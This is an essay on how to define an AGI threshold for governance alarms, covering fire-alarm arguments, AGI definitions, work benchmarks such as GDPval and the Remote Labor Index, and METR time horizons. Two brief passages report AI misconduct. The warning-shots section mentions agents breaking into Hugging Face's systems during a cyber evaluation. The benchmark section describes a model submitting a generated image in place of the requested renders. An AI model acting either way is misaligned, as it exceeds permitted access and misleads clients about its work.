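# Defining an AGI threshold for governance alarms

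## What an AGI alarm is and what its threshold has to say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ on each part of that description. Some contracts, company policies and policy proposals attach consequences to its arrival. For example, a business partner may lose a right, a developer may have to help a rival, or a government may intervene. Such an arrangement needs an AGI threshold, a stated condition that marks the arrival of AGI when a system meets it. It also needs an alarm, a public signal that a system has crossed the threshold or is about to, and a trigger, the rule that links the crossing to a duty, right or action.

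Ordinary monitoring of AI already produces data such as benchmark scores, incident reports and adoption figures, and each reader decides what they mean and whether to act. With an alarm, part of that decision is made in advance. For example, a river gauge measures the height of the water every hour. A flood siren adds no information about the river to those measurements. It works because somebody decided beforehand what height is too high and told residents to leave when they hear the siren.

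An AGI threshold is hard to define when people mean different things by AGI. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, brought about 80 people from government, industry and academia to the US Capitol to discuss AGI. According to its report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), one speaker described AGI as cognitive labour limited only by computing power. Another described "deception machines" that leave governments permanently uncertain, and another a system that can "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research. Each of these would need a different detector. Participants broadly agreed that the ambiguity makes it harder for policymakers to assess risks and design responses. The report's policy options include replacing academic benchmarks with operational thresholds, such as the ability to work autonomously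 over long periods.

### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that no alarm for AGI will ever sound in time in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) blog on 13 October 2017. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it, even when they began to cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while checking the others, who are doing the same.

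He argues that a fire alarm breaks this deadlock even though it is poor evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, so smoke under a door is better evidence. But the alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, that they can now leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky expects ambiguous signs of AGI but no clear alarm. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier to mechanise than many had thought. Sceptics can discount any later feat in the same way, and we have no other civilisations' histories to show which feats come ten years before AGI. People close to a breakthrough often cannot see it either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939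 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky's point is that "fifty years away" feels the same to the forecaster whether or not it is true. Two anecdotes cannot show how often such forecasts are wrong, and he does not claim that they always are. He concludes that there will be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI".

An AGI threshold falls under that exception because it is meant to detect a running system, but this means it gives less advance warning. The exception may also be narrower than it looks, since people can argue about whether the running system is AGI just as they argue about earlier signs.

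Katja Grace (2021) disputes the account of fire alarms itself. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stay put even though an alarm is also ringing. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do, then respond readily to a person in a vest. She thinks alarms work in several ways. They wake sleepers, hurt the ears, give a nervous person an impersonal reason to get up, and carry the authority of whoever will be angry if people stay. They also let people commit to leaving beforehand, when saying "if it rings, I'll go" doesn't reveal fear. She also does not think society needs an alarm to become cautious, and cites recombinant DNA, where worry spread from a few scientists to a whole field through ordinary argument.

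Her most useful observation for governance is that people build fire alarms. Somebody installed the detector, set its sensitivity and wrote the rule about leaving. AI has no equivalent because nobody has built one. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay points out that schools drill children to respond to the bell, so perhaps the training matters more than the signal.

Grace seems to have the stronger argument on whether an alarm is possible. Her mechanisms require people to agree on a procedure in advance, but not to agree about the evidence when the time comes. However, her reply depends on the detector. A manufacturer of smoke detectors can burn things to test the device, whereas nobody has a past AGI on which to calibrate a test. Grace concedes that an alarm resting on authority need not be better calibrated than a random person's judgement. An arbitrary alarm may still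 be worth having if people otherwise react too late, though it is a weak basis for a contract or a law.

### Alarms and warning shots

Many people in AI policy are waiting for a different signal, an accident or attack bad enough to change minds. People commonly call this a "warning shot" and often use the term interchangeably with "fire alarm". AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases from other technologies, distinguishes the two. Under the strict definition it quotes, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that makes people more worried about later ones, so it requires large-scale harm, while a fire alarm requires only common knowledge.

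The amount of harm an accident causes is a poor guide to the response. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused too little harm to measure, yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades, though utilities had already cancelled many planned ones. Chernobyl, in 1986, killed about 30 people within three months and contaminated much of Europe. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum, and governments agreed to two treaties, one on notifying each other of accidents and one on assistance.

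Nobody chooses when an incident happens or what people will conclude from it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post from the summer of 2026, says that to produce effective action an incident must come early enough, make an impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would probably not lead people to blame AI, since investigators have not even settled the origin of COVID-19. The post concludes that quite plausibly no incident will generate an adequate response. Its authors want an immediate halt to frontier development, which sets a high bar for "adequate", but people could disagree about what an incident means whatever policy one favors. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that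 a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that another observer can call the same event an easily patched bug.

Incidents do have one political advantage, which *Preparing for a warning shot* notes. They let advocates ask governments to respond to demonstrated failures instead of a forecast. A capability threshold falls between the two, because crossing it demonstrates an ability, but nobody has been harmed yet. It is uncertain whether that is enough to persuade anyone to act. *Warning Shots*, a separate post from August 2026, argues that a catastrophe isn't necessary, because governments seem to have grasped the power of nuclear weapons before seeing a detonation. It counts the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems during a cyber evaluation, among the less harmful events that can draw attention to the problem.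 An alarm based on test results will rarely be as vivid as that, so it depends more on what people promised in advance to do.

### Two definitions and what they leave out

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One of OpenAI's commitments depends on this definition. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical triggering condition. That condition is a forecast, and judging it requires knowing what would count as success.

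METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems, uses a more demanding definition. Its undated briefing *AGI* reserves the term for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work". The AI has to perform as well as an expert and be able to handle complicated projects that last for months. This definition thus specifies a share of work, a level of quality and a task length. The Charter doesn't specify a task length, so a system that beat people at most hour-long tasks but couldn't work coherently for more than a day might arguably satisfy the Charter, though it would not meet METR's definition.

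Both definitions work well enough in conversation, but a certifier, the person or body with authority to declare the threshold met, would soon face questions that neither definition answers.

Neither definition specifies which humans a system must outperform. Outperforming the average adult at a tax return is much easier than outperforming a tax accountant, and "expert" could mean a newly licensed professional or the best in the country. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to fix this, calling for definitions precise enough to give policymakers and regulators clear criteria. Its levels run from "Emerging" systems, which are on a par with unskilled people, to "Superhuman" ones, which outperform every skilled person. But as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,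 Where’s the Finish Line?* points out, the paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure human performance. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

Forecasts can depend heavily on how a threshold describes the work to be automated. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, who estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 44 years. A subset who were asked about all occupations instead gave a figure of 121 years. Commenters on his essay noted that this subset had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, the researchers evidently did not treat automating all tasks and automating all occupations as equivalent.

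The two definitions also omit a success rate. A system that finishes half of its months-long projects and one that finishes 95% of them can both "do" such projects, but the first fails ten times as often. Neither definition mentions cost, though a system that can do a lawyer's work at ten times a lawyer's fee will displace few lawyers. "Highly autonomous" and "automates" both suggest little supervision, but neither definition specifies how much is allowed.

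Because of these gaps, two assessors can reach opposite verdicts from the same results. Suppose a system handles 60% of economically valuable work better than the average worker, provided a person checks its output every afternoon. One assessor takes "most" to mean more than half and declares the Charter's definition met. Another says it isn't met, because a system under daily inspection is not highly autonomous. The text permits both readings, and a court might use neither. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms, warns that courts in many jurisdictions go by a term's ordinary meaning, which may not be the experts' meaning.

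Numerical thresholds remove some of this vagueness but risk what LawAI calls governance misspecification, in which a rule relies on a proxy that does not track, or stops tracking, what lawmakers cared about. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, while the controls grew steadily less effective.

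### An example bar

A concrete threshold makes these problems easier to examine. The example used from here on requires a system to cover at least 90% of non-physical occupations at professional quality, with 95% success on month-long tasks. A month is about 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. The example puts round numbers on METR's phrases, but nobody has proposed it as a threshold. It is more lenient than METR's wording on task length, because it requires one month where METR refers to "months".

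| What a threshold has to fix | OpenAI Charter | METR briefing | Example bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that counts | Economically valuable work | Non-physical work | Non-physical occupations |
| Share of it | "Most" | "Vast majority" | At least 90% |
| Quality | Better than humans | Expert | Professional |
| Task length | Not stated | Includes months-long projects | About 167 hours |
| Success rate | Not stated | Not stated | 95% |
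| Cost | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Supervision | "Highly autonomous" | "Automates" | Not stated |

The example bar includes numbers, but it doesn't specify cost, supervision, or which professional it means by "professional". It is a composite bar, meaning it combines several requirements, and turning it into a working alarm takes six steps.

The first part of the threshold is breadth, the share of a defined set of work that a system can do to a stated standard. Whoever sets the threshold has to define this set and decide, for example, whether it includes a surgeon's paperwork. The second part is reliability, the probability that the system completes a task of a given kind and length. Researchers often fix the success rate instead, at 50% or 80% for example, and report the system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at that rate, measured by how long the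 task takes a skilled human.

The threshold also needs a rule for combining breadth across occupations with reliability in each one. A system that succeeds every time in half the occupations and 90% of the time in the rest would meet a 95% threshold on average but miss it in half the occupations.

The next step is testing, which is slow with a bar this high. The testers need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks, and a single attempt by one person takes a month. They also have to choose the harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and manages its retries. After the tests, a certifier declares the result. The certifier can raise a false alarm by declaring the bar crossed when it is not, or make a miss by failing to declare it crossed when it is.

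The last part is the response. The trigger has to specify who acts, what they do and how soon, and those people have to accept it before the result comes in. In Grace's second film, the subjects heard the bell but waited for instructions. Without such a trigger, it is hard to dispute the claim in *AGI is not a milestone* that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event".

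## Breadth: deciding which work counts

The example bar requires a system to cover at least 90% of non-physical occupations. To check this, a certifier needs a list of the work, a rule for leaving out physical work, a weight for each item and a person to compare the system with. Researchers who test AI on human work have made these choices differently, and the same system can be close to the bar or far from it depending on the choices.

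### Tasks, projects or occupations

The list could consist of tasks (preparing a quote for a client), whole projects (turning a client's brief into a finished advertising video) or occupations (account manager). An occupation is the strictest unit because it bundles many tasks. Suppose every occupation consists of 20 tasks, one of which is persuading a reluctant client by phone, and a system can do all the others. It can do 95% of the tasks but can't take over any occupation.

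Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether the threshold is defined by tasks or occupations. In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

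This result is odd because, if occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than 2047. The gap was wider in the 2022 survey (2060 against 2164) and also appears in the older survey that Yudkowsky cites. Apart from the order of the questions, the reason may be that people who picture an occupation think of duties that no task list includes, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. Whatever the reason, these researchers would expect a threshold defined by tasks to be met decades before one defined by occupations.

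### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a list of tasks drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, which gave them 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a pricing spreadsheet. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

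Other professionals in the same occupation graded models on a subset of 220 tasks by ranking unlabelled work from models and humans. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the paper, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

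The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The researchers bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork who had already done the work for clients. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the human's finished work. The average project took the human 29 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators judge whether an agent's version is at least as good as the human's, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

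The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase since 2025 may come from better test conditions. Agents originally had one hour per project, but by July 2026 they had up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

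The two tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at a very high effort setting, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists it at 2.5% at medium effort. The difference in effort setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 70 points.

Brand and Burnham point to the length of the work, since RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. However, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on RLI were no lower on projects that took people longer, so length is probably not the main cause. The pass marks are also similar, since work passes on both tests if it is as good as the human's.

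The kind of output probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing and end in text or office documents. RLI includes a lot of 3D models, animation and design, partly because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Models are weaker at this work, and in early tests they had to do it on Linux desktops that could not run standard programs such as Photoshop. When one client wanted a floor plan and realistic renders of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator instead. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects it analysed and incomplete work, such as truncated videos, in 35.7%.

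GDPval mainly measures how well a model does a day's desk work from clear instructions, and RLI mainly measures how well it produces commissioned media. Neither score measures the share of the economy's work that AI can do. In both tests, the model receives a complete brief and submits its work once, whereas workers usually have to find out what somebody wants and then revise. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the prompt included less context. Brand and Burnham expect systems that score highly on such tests to be useful assistants for isolated tasks, but not to replace whole jobs.

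### Where physical work begins

METR's definition of AGI and the example bar both restrict the list to non-physical work, but most occupations mix physical and non-physical tasks. GDPval handled this by using GPT-4o to label each occupation's tasks in O*NET, a US government database, as digital or non-digital. It counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to frequent and important tasks.

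Under this rule, an occupation with 61% digital tasks is on the list, while one with 59% is excluded, including its digital tasks. The certifier must then decide what it means for a system to cover the 61% occupation. If the system must do the whole job, it needs a body for the physical tasks. If it only has to do the digital part, the certifier is counting tasks, even though the threshold refers to occupations.

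Test designers also leave out work for reasons unrelated to physical labour. Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues judged 43 of them suitable and ended up with projects from 23. They excluded local photography because it is physical, but also search engine optimisation, because results take time to appear, and back-end programming, because evaluators cannot easily inspect it in a web browser. They left out tutoring and customer service because both involve talking to clients. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge or proprietary software.

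These are sensible ways to make a test repeatable. But a system could score 100% on either test without teaching, managing or negotiating with anyone, and few people would call those activities physical work. To include them, testers would need people to play the pupils, staff and clients in every run, which would make the test slower and its results less consistent.

### How much each item counts

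Even with an agreed list, the result depends on the weights. The table below describes an invented economy with five non-physical occupations. The system can do all the tasks in three of them and none in the other two.

| Occupation | Tasks on the list | Share of hours worked | Hourly wage | Can the system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agent | 40 | 50% | $20 | Yes |
| Bookkeeper | 30 | 25% | $25 | Yes |
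| Paralegal | 22 | 15% | $30 | Yes |
| Architect | 5 | 7% | $50 | No |
| Judge | 3 | 3% | $90 | No |

The system can do 92 of the 100 tasks, so it passes a 90% bar if every task counts equally. It also barely passes if the certifier weights the work by hours, since the three occupations it can do account for 90% of the hours. But those occupations account for only 77% of wages, so it fails if the certifier weights by pay. It fails by more if each occupation counts equally, because it can do only three of the five.

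Each of these weights has a drawback. Equal weights for occupations give a handful of judges as much influence as half the workforce, and the result depends on how finely statisticians divide jobs. If they split architects into two occupations, the system's share drops from 60% to 50% without any change in its abilities. Equal weights for tasks have the same problem, since whoever writes the list decides whether "prepare the accounts" is one task or ten. Hours and wages are harder to manipulate this way. Wages also seem closer to what OpenAI's Charter means by "economically valuable work", though they give no weight to unpaid work.

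GDPval mixes these approaches. Its designers used wages to choose the occupations but gave each one the same number of tasks, so every occupation has equal weight in the score. RLI's automation rate counts every project equally, and Mazeika and colleagues also report the dollars an agent would have earned. The two measures could differ widely, because half the projects cost $200 or less while a few cost more than $10,000. A system that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most $24,000 of the $143,991 available, or 17%.

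Wage weights also change as AI spreads. Suppose two kinds of work each earn $50 billion a year, and a system takes over one of them so cheaply that spending on it falls to $10 billion. The system's coverage of the market by value drops from 50% to 17%, although its abilities have not changed. A threshold with wage weights therefore has to fix them at a base year, as GDPval does by using figures from May 2024, even though they will slowly go out of date.

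### Who the system has to beat

The example bar requires "professional quality", which could mean different standards depending on the professional. GDPval's professionals have at least four years' experience and a record of promotion. The projects in RLI cost clients about $22 per hour of human work, so the comparison is often with an inexpensive freelancer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition of AGI for its forecasts, requiring a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

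The choice of definition can change whether a system qualifies in a single occupation. A system slightly better than the median accountant outperforms more than half of all accountants and could reasonably count as professional. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, it would still have to outperform most of the rest.

An employer may have another standard, since it needs someone who can do its own work in its own way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work tasks at Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a single research organisation with unusual work, so this is weak evidence about jobs such as bookkeeping. But it suggests that a manager might not hire a model even if its output compares well with human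 output in a test.

People also disagree about quality. Any two of GDPval's expert graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a threshold needs several graders per item and a rule for settling disagreements.

Some popular scores involve no humans. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs its own version of GDPval in which an AI judge compares models' work. The news item *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second version of this test, which uses Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Brand and Burnham point out about the original version that such ratings rank models against each other and don't measure how often a model matches a person. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls that model "state-of-the-art" on professional work. That description has the same limitation, because the best available system may still be worse than an ordinary professional.

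A threshold should also specify whether the professionals in its human baseline can use AI. Many now do, and if the baseline includes their AI tools, it rises as those tools improve. A system would then have to outperform a person assisted by that same system, which may never happen in work where a person's checks improve the result. A baseline of professionals working without AI stays fixed, but it becomes harder to measure as fewer people work that way.

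### How much counts as "most"

If "most" in OpenAI's Charter means more than half, GPT-5.2 Pro arguably met that part of the definition on GDPval's tasks by February 2026, since graders preferred its work outright 60% of the time. On RLI, even the best system of November 2026 falls short, with an automation rate of 41.3% counting ties. Two parties to a contract that used this definition could therefore each pick the test that suits them.

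Higher shares leave less room for this, but it still matters which work a system can't do. On a list of 44 occupations, the example bar of 90% requires 40, so a system can meet the bar while failing at four. Those four may be minor, or they may be the ones that governments worry about most. For example, a government that fears AI systems will soon design their successors would care a great deal whether AI research was among the four.

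AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute avoid this choice by requiring every occupation, but then a single job can block the threshold indefinitely. For example, if nobody accepts sermons from a machine, the threshold is not met, even if machines do all other work. Requiring 90% or 95% of occupations seems more workable for an alarm, perhaps with a short list of occupations that the system must be able to do.

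The share also depends on whether unfinished work counts. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is a leaderboard for 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Its top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks but scores 77.4%, which presumably includes partial credit. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each pass about 43%, roughly double their automation rates on RLI. The pass rate seems the better guide for an alarm about replacing workers, since somebody has to finish whatever the system leaves incomplete.

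### Testing abilities instead of work

Another option is to test the mental abilities that work requires, rather than list kinds of work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities, including reasoning, visual processing and several kinds of memory. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed by analysing decades of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10% to an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI.

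GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience (for example, recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day).

Weighting abilities equally is as much a choice as weighting occupations equally. GPT-5 earned 36 of 40 points on general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, so a certifier who counted only those four would have scored it 90%. It earned 8 of 30, or 27%, on the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall with a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the theory fixes the list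 of abilities, but whoever applies it still chooses the weights and the rule for combining the results. It also finds that the definition leaves open whether a system must act on its own or may wait for prompts.

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), lists ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as attention, learning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions, and work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The framework does not combine the results for each faculty into a total score.

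The sample would consist of adults with at least an upper secondary education, chosen to represent the population. They would be a reasonable comparison for attention or memory but a poor one for specialist work. Most adults cannot draft a merger agreement, so a system could outperform nearly all of them and still produce one that no law firm would use.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet this standard. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all ten. The true share is higher, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but it is still much less than half.

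Neither framework provides current scores for the strongest models. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores as its examples. DeepMind's paper profiles only hypothetical systems, because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build some of the missing tests.

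Ability tests are attractive mainly because they take little human time. A person can answer a reasoning puzzle in minutes, and one set of puzzles is relevant to many jobs. By contrast, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model at a time requires about a year of full-time expert work per model. AI judges need less human time but are not yet good enough. The Center for AI Safety built one for RLI and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. This judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, whereas human evaluators put it at 6.25%.

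But cheap tests are a poor substitute for testing the work itself if they do not predict which systems can do it. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ability test and 1.67% on RLI. Both scores may be accurate, since Hendrycks and colleagues state that their test does not directly predict automation. It measures whether an AI has the abilities of one well-educated person, and no such person could do 90% of non-physical occupations. Even a score of 100% would therefore not establish that a system meets the example bar.

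Employers can infer something about a job applicant's untested abilities from test results because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who reasons well can usually also remember yesterday's meeting. GPT-5's profile shows that this does not hold for AI, so a certifier cannot make the same inference about an AI system.

Ability tests might still save money by showing when a system is not worth testing further. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. However, developers can sometimes work around a weakness, for example by giving a model very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe this practice, doubt that it will work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If it did, a system could do a month-long job while still scoring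 zero for memory storage.

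## Reliability: success rates on long tasks

The example bar also requires a system to succeed at 95% of month-long tasks, and nobody has measured anything like that. The nearest existing measure is the time horizon, which METR usually reports at a 50% success rate. Extrapolating from 50% to 95% involves a good deal of guesswork.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks. Sixty-six of these, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

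The first step is to measure how long the tasks take people. Professionals with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempted most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long.

Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the system's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The formula can be written as:

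p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For example, a system with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. The real systems that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

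A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time the system spends working. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR tracks the results. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems isn't a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share them out. By the same reasoning, a month-long task has to be a single project whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

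### How far the measurements reach

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its results on a larger suite of 228 tasks. The table gives some of the new values.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
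| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

On the older suite, the best model's horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the newer one, it has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Estimates for any single model are very uncertain, though, and Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from under three hours to over twelve.

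The most recent model in METR's log is Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May 2026. METR has also published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ with the test conditions. When it added Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is about a tenth of the 167 hours in the example bar, and the success rate at that length is only 50%. Long tasks are scarce, and METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more.

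METR also warns that its timings come from people who are new to the code or data they are working on. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. If the same ratio held for longer projects, a month's work for a contractor would take an experienced employee between 9 and 33 hours. A threshold that refers to "month-long tasks" therefore has to specify whose month, or the two sides of a contract could disagree by a factor of ten.

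The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, they don't involve other people, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, whereas they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. However, AI systems improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

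Equal multiples of time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. How difficulty rises between 16 and 167 hours is unknown.

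### Work other than software

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, while the example bar covers 90% of non-physical occupations. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other domains, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The data for many of these domains are weaker than the data for software.

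So a system may have one horizon for programming and another, perhaps a hundred times shorter, for something else. In some domains it may not have a horizon at all. The method assumes that success falls as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects. If a system completes 40% of projects whether they take a person five hours or fifty, there is no task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. A certifier would have to report success rates for such work directly.

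### From 50% to 95%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

success = 2^(−t/T50)

T50 is the 50% time horizon, which under this model is the agent's half-life. This explains why a system that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's part of a project and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

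Solving the formula for t gives a horizon of T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5) at success rate p. Relative to the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times as long, the 95% horizon 0.074 times as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long.

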